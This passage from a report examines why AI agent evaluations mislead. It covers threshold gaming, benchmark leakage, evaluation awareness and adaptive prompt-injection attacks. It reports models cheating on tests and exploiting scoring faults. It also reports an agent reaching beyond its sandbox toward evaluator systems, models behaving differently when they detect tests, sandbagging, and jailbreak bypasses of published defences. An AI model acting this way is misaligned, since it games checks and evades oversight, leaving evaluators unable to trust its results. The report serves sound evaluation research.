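This is negative for any N of three or more, so adding a mediocre trial lowers the threshold. If a search has run 30 trials and adds 30 more that all score exactly the average, the threshold falls by about a fifth. Someone running a search could therefore get a preferred strategy accepted by padding the record with copies of an average one.

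Gençay demonstrated this with a script that inserted 30 near-average strategies into 12 recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18, and in four of the searches the system then accepted a strategy. Two defences, setting a minimum value for V and never letting the threshold fall, each reduced that number to one.

The evidence that an AI model would discover the trick unprompted is weak. When the model guiding the search could see the threshold, a median of 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not. The median was 64% with a threshold that could not fall. Each median comes from three searches, all with the same model, and the difference almost disappeared under other definitions of a near-copy.

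A similar rule for the office agent could avoid the problem. For pass-or-fail scenarios, the company can calculate the noise from the number of scenarios and the failure rate it considers unacceptable, instead of estimating V from the scores. Testing more configurations would then only make the threshold harder to beat.

Gençay found that about 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones, which suggests that the threshold was too strict. But using the smaller number during the search would give the system another way to lower the threshold, because near-copies would reduce both of its factors at once. Gençay therefore kept the full count in the threshold and reported the smaller one afterwards.

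The searches could also have stopped much sooner. Under a rule that ended the search once the threshold had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row, they stopped after eight or nine trials instead of about 103. They also certified nothing, and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

### What a strict threshold misses

None of Gençay's searches contained a strategy known to be good, so they can't show how often the rule would reject a good one. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, tested this with artificial data. Each run had 40 strategies, five of which had a real advantage. A strategy had to pass four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and if none passed, the system chose nothing. The table gives results from 400 runs at each strength of the real advantage, measured by its typical t-statistic.

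| Typical t-statistic of the good strategies | Wrong choices without the tests | Runs in which the tests accepted a strategy | Wrong choices among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zheng concludes that the tests eliminate false discoveries when the real advantage is weak. The second row supports this, because the tests accepted a strategy in about 19 runs and were never wrong. Accepting the top scorer in 19 runs chosen at random would have produced four or five mistakes. The first row does not support the conclusion, because 40% of the accepted strategies were worthless, though that figure means little with only about seven acceptances. When the advantage was strong, the top-scoring strategy was almost always good even without the tests, so they prevented almost no mistakes. In the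 third row, they also rejected every candidate in 40% of runs.

In a version of the experiment based on real market data, the tests at first rejected every strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4.0. The output was the same as if every strategy had been bad. Zheng had applied the tests to total returns, where swings in the whole market obscured each strategy's own gains. After he subtracted the market's return, the tests accepted a good strategy in 98% of runs at that t-statistic.

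A release test for agents could have the same kind of fault, perhaps because a scoring rule counts some harmless action as a leak. The company can check for this by running a scripted agent that takes the correct action in every scenario, since the test must be faulty if that agent fails.

### One success or repeated success

Even without selection, a score can also mislead if it comes from a single attempt at each task. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3% and passes the rest, its score will stay at 97% when the questions are repeated. If instead it has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, it will get only about 86% of them right five times in a row. These two cases look the same in a single run. Agents do fail inconsistently. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, even the most consistent model's results varied on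 18% of tasks.

This matters for the office agent because each scenario stands for a situation it will meet many times. Suppose that, with a certain kind of invoice, the agent obeys the hidden instruction and sends out the client list once in every 50 attempts. It has a 98% chance of passing one run of that scenario and a 90% chance of passing all five of five runs. The chance that it handles 100 such invoices in real use without ever sending out the list is 13%.

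## Answers and clues that leak into the test environment

Leaked information can turn a benchmark score of zero into a perfect one, whereas luck in choosing a winner adds only a few points to a typical score. The financial form of leakage is look-ahead bias, where a simulated strategy uses data that nobody had at the time of the trade. It can be hard to notice, as when a backtest uses the companies in a share index today and so leaves out those that shrank or failed along the way. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) found that this choice alone had a surprisingly large effect, and warned that it may be impossible to remove every such bias from a simulation.

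### Which errors matter

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, introduced five look-ahead errors one at a time and kept everything else the same. They used daily prices for 439 American and 186 Chinese stocks, with test years from 2016 to 2024. In the correct version, a strategy uses prices up to one day's close, buys at the next day's open and holds the top-ranked tenth of the stocks. The table shows American results for ridge regression, a statistical model that learns from past price data, and for a momentum rule, which ranks stocks by their recent return.

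| Error | Ridge regression | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sharpe ratio) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Rolling averages reach three days into the future | +19.43 | 0.00 |
| Strategy sees the whole day's prices but buys at that day's open | +21.65 | +5.41 |
| Strategy buys at the same closing price it used to decide | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Data scaled by averages over the whole period | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links between stocks estimated partly from later returns | −0.05 | 0.00 |

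The effect of a leak depends on how much the leaked data reveal about the profit. A day's closing price shows directly whether a purchase at that day's open made money, while an average over many years reveals almost nothing about which stock will rise this week. The strategy must also be able to use the leak. The momentum rule ignores the rolling averages, so the error in them did not help it. For ridge regression, both large errors raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years.

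A Sharpe ratio of 20 should alert any reviewer, and Gencay advises suspecting the data whenever the ratio is 10 or higher. But smaller leaks produce believable results. In *The Illusion of Alpha* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026), scaling with averages that included data from up to 16 days ahead raised Sharpe ratios from 0.15–0.57 to 1.15–2.84. Most of the experiment used artificial prices for 30 stocks, so the size of the increase is only a rough guide.

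One way to detect look-ahead is to replace all the data after some date with random numbers and rerun the test. If anything the strategy saw before that date changes, later data must have leaked in. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested such a check by planting four kinds of leak. In one market period, the check missed three of the four, including one that put the next day's return in the agent's instructions, because the chosen dates were not days when the agent made a decision. With better dates, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

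### Prices the model has already read

Replaying a run can't reveal what a language model memorized in training. If a model finished training in 2024, its training data may include how a company's shares reacted to its results in 2022, so a backtest on 2022 may be contaminated even if the simulator is perfect.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) studied 598 earnings announcements by large American companies. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the share-price reaction for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. With 598 announcements, this 5.9-point gap is at most about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be luck. A strategy of buying before every announcement also made almost all of its profit in 2020, so a model that tended to predict rises might have done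 better before the cutoff without remembering anything.

Wang's comparison of named and disguised companies is better evidence of memory. When an agent based on Google's Gemini could see the company's name, it gained 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement afterward. The gain did not appear when Wang hid the names and dates. Rising share prices would have helped the agent in both tests, so they don't explain the difference. But this was the largest gain among many comparisons, so selection probably exaggerates it. Even with any help from memory, none of the agents beat the simple policy of buying before every announcement.

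*Profit Mirage* (2025) found that five trading agents all did worse in a half-year after the training cutoff than in one before it. One agent's Sharpe ratio fell by 56%. Half a year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well, and the five results aren't independent because all the agents used the same model and traded in the same market.

### Files, the web and the scoring program

Agent tests can leak through training data in the same way. They can also leak while the agent is at work, through files in the test environment, the open web or the program that scores the run. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, searched for leaks of this second kind in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They used a language model as a judge, and counted a run as misleading only if the records linked the leak to credit that the agent had not earned. Where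 they had a fair comparison, they measured the inflation as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

The share of misleading runs was zero in five sets of runs and 67% in Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions. An average across the sets would mean little, because five of them contained only runs that already looked suspicious. Four of the five sets with no misleading runs came from internal test suites, whose answers are presumably not online. Among 53 runs that people had checked, the judge caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones.

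The 15-point gain in the *Arctic-SWE* software-repair trials is a realistic measure of how much leftover files can raise scores, though some of it may have come from the network. Shao and colleagues describe a subtler clue in a constructed example, where a program had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The test happened to list causes before their effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, and one that did not scored 0.018. The office agent would have a similar clue if the poisoned invoice always came last in its folder.

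Leaked answers inflate a score only if the agent uses them. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two models, reports that all four of its agent benchmarks exposed answers to some degree, through stored project history or web search. The developer removed the history before testing and found no significant cheating in its runs.

Agents that search the web can find benchmark answers there because many benchmarks are public. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on six sets of medical questions. In the most exposed set, the main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of one group of these right, compared with 84.4% of the questions where its searches turned up only signs of the benchmark. The researchers estimate that leakage inflated scores by up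 to 4%, but this assumes that the groups of questions were equally hard, which they may not have been. On the most exposed set, the agent did better when its searches turned up no trace of the benchmark (90.2%) than when they did (86.1%), perhaps because it searched longer on hard questions.

The gap was much larger on Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a difference of 0.447. Shao and colleagues describe this as the effect of removing access to the answer. But they seem to have averaged the runs that didn't copy the paper rather than run an experiment that blocked access to it, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

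The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found far lower rates in its own test records from 2025. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by looking up answers online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 doing this, and both were among the most capable models it tested.

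Faults in scoring programs can matter more. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, another hacking test, agents passed in 4.8% of runs by causing the required effect without exploiting the intended software flaw. In one case in the audit by Shao and colleagues, the scoring program gave full marks to an empty submission, so G was 1.00. The agent didn't need to cheat or even notice the fault. Inflation was at least 0.447 in all five cases where they could measure G, but they chose these cases because a comparison existed, so the figures show how large the effect can be but not its usual size.

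### One model, three estimates

Once evaluators detect cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, faced this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

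| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and each way of treating runs with cheating has a flaw. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly. Excluding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

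METR was also somewhat reassured by the openness of this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tests. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. When AISI later asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews the records by hand and believes no undetected cheating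 has inflated its published scores.

### Why counting trials does not remove a leak

A score on a leaky test has three parts:

score = true value + leak + noise

Corrections for selection address only the noise. Suppose the company tests 40 configurations that would each obey a hidden instruction in 15% of similar live cases, but do so in only 5% of sandbox cases because the poisoned invoices there have suspicious file names. The best of the 40 should fail about 2% of the 200 scenarios. A perfect correction for selection would raise the estimate to 5%, still a third of the live rate. Testing the winner on fresh invoices with the same kind of file name would also give 5%.

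The deflated Sharpe ratio has the same limitation. With 40 independent, worthless strategies and five years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio is about 0.98. The deflated ratio uses this as its threshold, so a strategy that scores 0.98 gets a deflated ratio of 0.5. If a leak adds 2 to every strategy's Sharpe ratio, the best rises to 2.98, but the threshold stays at 0.98 because neither the number of trials nor the spread of their scores changes. The deflated ratio therefore rises above 0.99. The strategies' ranks don't change either, so the probability of backtest overfitting doesn't reveal the leak.

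A leak rarely helps every candidate equally, so a longer search is more likely to select one that exploits it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, averages that included future data helped ridge regression enormously but didn't help the momentum rule, so a search over both would have chosen ridge regression because of the error. Likewise, if one of the company's engineers adds an instruction to distrust oddly named files, that configuration may score best in the sandbox but be no safer with real invoices.

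### When a leak hides danger

In a capability test, a leak usually makes the agent look more able than it is. If the skill is useful, the buyer gets a less capable agent than expected. But when the test measures a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, the leak makes the agent look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards.

A leak in a safety test can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an office agent finds a file showing that it fails if the client list leaves the company. It can pass by keeping the list inside, even if it would have sent it without that warning. It may also share the payroll with an outsider and still pass, because no rule checks for that. A real mailbox contains no file of scoring rules, so the agent may send the client list after release.

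The benchmark audits by Shao and colleagues, CAISI and METR measured how leaks affect capability scores, but none measured a leak that improved a safety score. The argument that leaks can hide danger therefore relies on reasoning rather than a measured effect. Capability scores can also understate what a model can do, either because the evaluator counts all cheating as failure or because the model recognises a test of dangerous skills and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

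Cheating on a capability test can be evidence about safety. A setup error made one of AISI's hacking tasks impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Although the task couldn't measure the model's skill at the intended problem, it showed that the model would go beyond the limits of its assignment.

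An agent may also learn about its testers even if it finds no answers or scoring rules. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was and why. At first, its only outside network access was to the language models it needed. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name, and recognised the cloud provider and hardware. It also found the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted, and used them to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research.

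AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information. The researchers had told it to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover but not how often one would look during ordinary work. The agent also concluded that it was inside a test. Removing more details may not prevent this because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test, as AISI points out.

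## Models that recognise when they are being tested

An agent that recognises a sandbox may still behave as it would with real mail and files, and recognition biases its safety score only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Researchers measure whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it mentions a possible test unprompted, and whether recognising a test changes how it acts.

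### How recognition biases a score

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, describe a model's behaviour as a mixture of two policies, one for situations that it treats as tests and one for everything else. Averaged over many tasks, the mixture gives

sandbox failure rate = a × F₁ + (1 − a) × F₂

live failure rate = b × F₁ + (1 − b) × F₂

- a is the share of sandbox runs that the model treats as tests.
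- b is the share of live tasks that it treats as tests.
- F₁ is its failure rate when it treats the situation as a test.
- F₂ is its failure rate when it doesn't.

If the sandbox and live tasks are otherwise equally hard, subtracting one rate from the other gives

live rate − sandbox rate = (a − b) × (F₂ − F₁)

Suppose the office agent treats 90% of sandbox runs and 5% of live tasks as tests, and fails 4% of the time when it thinks it is being tested (F₁) and 20% when it doesn't (F₂). It will fail 5.6% of sandbox runs but 19.2% of live tasks. If the agent is instead careless when nothing seems real, so that F₁ is 20% and F₂ is 4%, it will fail 18.4% of sandbox runs but only 4.8% of live tasks, and the sandbox will make it look more dangerous than it is. If F₁ and F₂ are equal, there is no bias, however good the agent is at spotting tests.

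### Telling a test from real use

Needham, Edkins and colleagues built a widely used detection test in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). A model has to classify 1,000 transcripts as coming from either evaluations or real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave 500 chat transcripts from this work to 37 open models. They scored each model by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819, and 13 of the 37 did no better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, and making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

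Much of this skill was sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of 5,733 prompts that included real requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written like casual chat. On this set, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491 and that of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both models scored above 0.9 on test prompts in benchmark style but near zero on real prompts in the same style, because they labelled almost every prompt in that style a test.

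Larger commercial models are much better at detecting traditional tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, collected transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 taking traditional tests of alignment, coding and question answering, along with real ChatGPT conversations. They gave each complete transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it was a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations.

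Format mattered a lot here too. The detector's written reasoning mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms came largely from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. When the researchers took real conversations and had GPT-5.2 write only the next reply, the detection rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

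The 99% figure is an upper limit on what GPT-5.2 noticed during the tests, because the detector saw the whole transcript and its only task was to judge it. A model in the middle of a coding task may never consider whether it is being tested, so a in the formula above could be far below 99%.

### What a model says unprompted

Williams and colleagues also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In two groups of alignment tests, the model wrote that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It far more often reasoned about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, such as how a grader would score its answer. OpenAI calls this metagaming, and it appeared in 62% to 76% of those test runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

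A model that could identify a test when asked but never mentions it may not have noticed, or may have noticed without writing it down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of unspoken awareness in six open models. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe distinguished honesty-test questions from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to these questions.

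The probe also did little to predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. These low correlations are weaker evidence of a disconnect than they seem, because when only 5% of answers show any awareness, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.38 even if the probe picks out exactly those answers. The probe may also have been responding partly to the format of the honesty questions.

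Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from a tool that translates a model's activations into text. In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, nobody mentioned grading, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well, repeatedly pointing the user towards friends and a therapist. In other transcripts, the tool's output indicated that the model thought the setting was fake and designed to test whether it would refuse, yet it complied with the request. Anthropic drew most of these cases from early-version transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they show that both reactions occur but not how often.

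### Steering a model towards or away from awareness

Comparing runs where a model's reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't can be misleading. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that, on one set of harmful requests, the open model QwQ-32B carried out the task in 16.4% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8% of those where it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem think it more likely that the requests in the second group were less harmful to begin with than that awareness made the model safer.

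They therefore changed the models' awareness of being tested. They found a direction in each model's activations that correlated with mentions of a test, then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken it. On requests not used to find the direction, QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned a test 17.7% of the time before the edit. The rate rose to 57.9% when they strengthened the direction and fell to 0.8% when they weakened it.

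Next, they gave three models about 150 harmful tasks, such as using a document tool to forge an academic transcript. Each task had one version with a real institution, such as Stanford University, and one with an invented name, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

| Model | Institution | Unmodified | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
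| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

QwQ-32B and Distill-Qwen-32B took more harmful actions when their awareness of being tested was increased and fewer when it was reduced, so a test they recognised would overstate the danger. Qwen3-32B became much more harmful when Abdelnabi and Salem suppressed its awareness, which suggests that a recognised test would overstate its safety. With 150 tasks per cell, changes of a few points could be chance, but Qwen3-32B's increases of 22 and 30 points are too large to be. However, this model also became slightly more harmful when they increased its awareness, so the editing itself may have weakened its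 refusals.

Steering made no significant difference on two other sets of harmful requests, where a judge model decided whether each answer fulfilled the request. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest the judge may have missed partial refusals.

Fan and colleagues found a much larger effect using a cruder method. They gave 17 models 313 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play prompt meant to bypass safeguards. To test for a causal effect, they started the model's reasoning with a fixed statement that it was being evaluated. The share of safe answers rose by 33% on average, and for QwQ-32B it rose from 9% to 98%. However, the statement may have worked partly as a hint to refuse, regardless of what the model would have inferred about its situation on its own.

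QwQ-32B therefore became far safer in one experiment and more harmful in the other. A plausible reason is that the two interventions led the model to expect different kinds of test. Fan and colleagues told it that it was being evaluated, which favours refusal. Abdelnabi and Salem's editing also raised the share of QwQ-32B's responses that treated the request as fictional, from 32% to 71%, and forging a transcript from a fictional university would harm nobody. Even without editing, all three models forged documents for invented institutions far more often than for real ones.

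Statements about context in the prompt can also raise or lower models' compliance with harmful requests. Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models on 200 such requests. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when models were told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed the average but raised one model's compliance by 30 points. On average, models complied slightly more often when told about a grader than when told that the situation was real, so these averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use.

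Only 21 of the 140 effects in that experiment were statistically significant, so most models showed no clear change under most labels. Recognising a test may also not affect a model's answer. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers in 94.4% of the cases where its reasoning had leaned towards refusal. Testers also cannot use a model's skill at detecting tests as a general proxy for a change in its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues compared 15 pairs of awareness measures and found a significant correlation in only one.

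An agent that remembers earlier tests in a suite may more easily recognise that it is being tested. Fan and colleagues gave models a record of their five most recent test items, which made them 2.55 times as likely to recognise the test and raised their safety scores by 28.2%. If the office agent remembers earlier scenarios, it may look safer on the 150th than on the first. The effect may differ in size for the office agent, because the researchers also gave the models background on safety evaluations and prompted them to consider whether they were in one.

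### What the developers of current models report

Heidari and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The card describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

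Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 also covers the opposite danger, a model mistaking a real situation for a simulation. Its auditors scored how readily models took seriously harmful actions after concluding that nothing was real, and Mythos 5.1 did this much less than Mythos 5. They also looked for reasoning that distorts the evidence to reach a convenient conclusion, such as that the environment must be simulated and no care is needed. An agent that reasons this way could do more harm in live use than a sandbox test would suggest, even if it doesn't tend to behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

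Good test results can be hard to interpret, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. But Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before release, concluded from its own tests that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

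The formula supports this conclusion, because if a model treats every sandbox run as a test, a equals 1 and the sandbox measures only F₁. Astra's clean record would then be consistent with both a model that never exceeds its permissions and one that exceeds them only when it detects no test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

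Some evaluators have gone further and withheld their results. Anthropic says it left out the full results of a test involving blackmail and other crimes because Claude Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason. These cautious judgements about what a test can show do not measure how much the model's behaviour would change in real use.

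### Where the malware comparison fails

Evasive malware checks for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's tools, and may crash, stall or imitate a harmless program if it finds them. Security researchers call such a check a red pill, and they call an attempt to hide the analysis environment from it a blue pill.

A language model can be trained to do the same. Aonzo and colleagues point to experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a changed year in the prompt. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. These experiments show that a language model can behave conditionally, but not that ordinary training produces such behaviour.

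The comparison with evasive malware is weakest on how the behaviour arises. People write evasive malware to fool analysts, while a model could learn to behave differently in tests by accident. Aonzo and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including badly specified rewards and pressure to score well, and argue that the comparison holds whether or not the model has goals of its own. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls the analogy "illustrative rather than exact" because models acquire their behaviour through training, and because the difference between a test and real use can be vague and depend on meaning, with no single feature to check for, such as a virtual machine.

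Evidence from training suggests that models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues examined successive versions of the open Olmo 3 models and found an internal distinction between tests and real use after initial training on text. The distinction grew stronger when the developers trained the models on example answers, then stayed about the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful answers, and that rate changed little afterwards. A model that has completed many graded exercises may have learned that certain kinds of task come with a grader.

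Whether a reaction to being tested was designed or learned by accident affects the direction of the bias. Evasive malware looks safer under analysis because its author designed it to. A model that learned its reaction by accident can look safer or more dangerous, as the steering results show, so testers can't correct for recognition by assuming that every sandbox score is too good.

Picking the configuration with the best sandbox score can, however, favour evasive behaviour that nobody designed. Suppose 39 of the company's 40 configurations fail 5% of the time both in the sandbox and in live use. The last one behaves differently in the mock office, failing only 1% of scenarios there but 10% of live tasks. On 200 scenarios, it has about an 81% chance of failing fewer than any other configuration. The company would then release the configuration most likely to fail in live use, even though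 neither its engineers nor the model had tried to deceive anyone.

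## Repeated red-teaming against the same defences

Developers also pay people to attack the configuration they plan to release, a practice called red-teaming, and then fix whatever breaks. They usually run the same attacks again after the fixes, and far fewer work.

Suppose the company's red team tries 200 poisoned invoices on the office agent, and 60 of them make it leak the client list. Engineers study those 60 runs and patch the configuration, perhaps by rewriting the agent's instructions, retraining the model or adding a filter. When they rerun the 60 invoices, only 3 still work, and the company announces that the patch stops 95% of successful attacks.

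Some of that fall could have happened without a patch. If each of the 200 invoices works 30% of the time, about 60 will succeed on the first run, but rerunning those 60 on the unpatched agent would produce only about 18 successes. A useless patch would seem to stop 70% of the attacks. The company can correct for this by running the 60 invoices several times with and without the patch.

A bigger problem is that the engineers built the patch from these invoices, so the invoices are now in-sample data. Patches, like the ten narrow instructions in the earlier example, can stop every known attack without changing the success rate of new ones. Correcting for the number of trials won't reveal this, and writing more attacks won't help if the engineers patch each one separately. A company that releases the agent after its first clean run may have blocked only the attacks it already knew about.

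### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker arrives after the last patch and can look for whatever it missed. For a given scenario, let s(a, D) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence D. Then

fixed-set rate = average of s(a, D) over the attacks on the list

adaptive rate = highest s(a, D) among the attacks that an attacker can find

The second rate depends on the attacker's skill, budget and knowledge of the defence, so it has no single value. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how far apart the two rates can be. They attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and some against prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

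The researchers used programs that revise an attack after seeing how the defence responds, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring program. The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Name | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
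| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

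The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to overfitting, since public attack sets are small and defences trained on known attacks often fail against new ones. They say training has made image models meaningfully robust only when each step used new attacks generated against the current model, and then only to the kinds of attack included.

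These adaptive rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed in live use, because the researchers set no tight limit on computing power, chose the method they thought most likely to break each defence, and in some cases let the attacker see a detector's confidence score. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and people in 100%, but the human figure counts a success by anyone in the group. The study's clearest result is that a low success rate for fixed attacks did not mean that a defence was strong.

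### What later studies found

Follow-up studies in 2026 mostly found the same pattern, with smaller gaps in some settings. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best on fixed attacks. That figure comes from 40 cases selected as vulnerable, and the study reports only the most successful attack for each defence, so the rate across all cases would probably be lower. *PIArena* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing defences, reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

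One type of defence did hold: a filter written in ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on models that held secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The filter checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets that a program can recognise, but it would be harder to write one that decides whether a particular colleague should receive a particular file.

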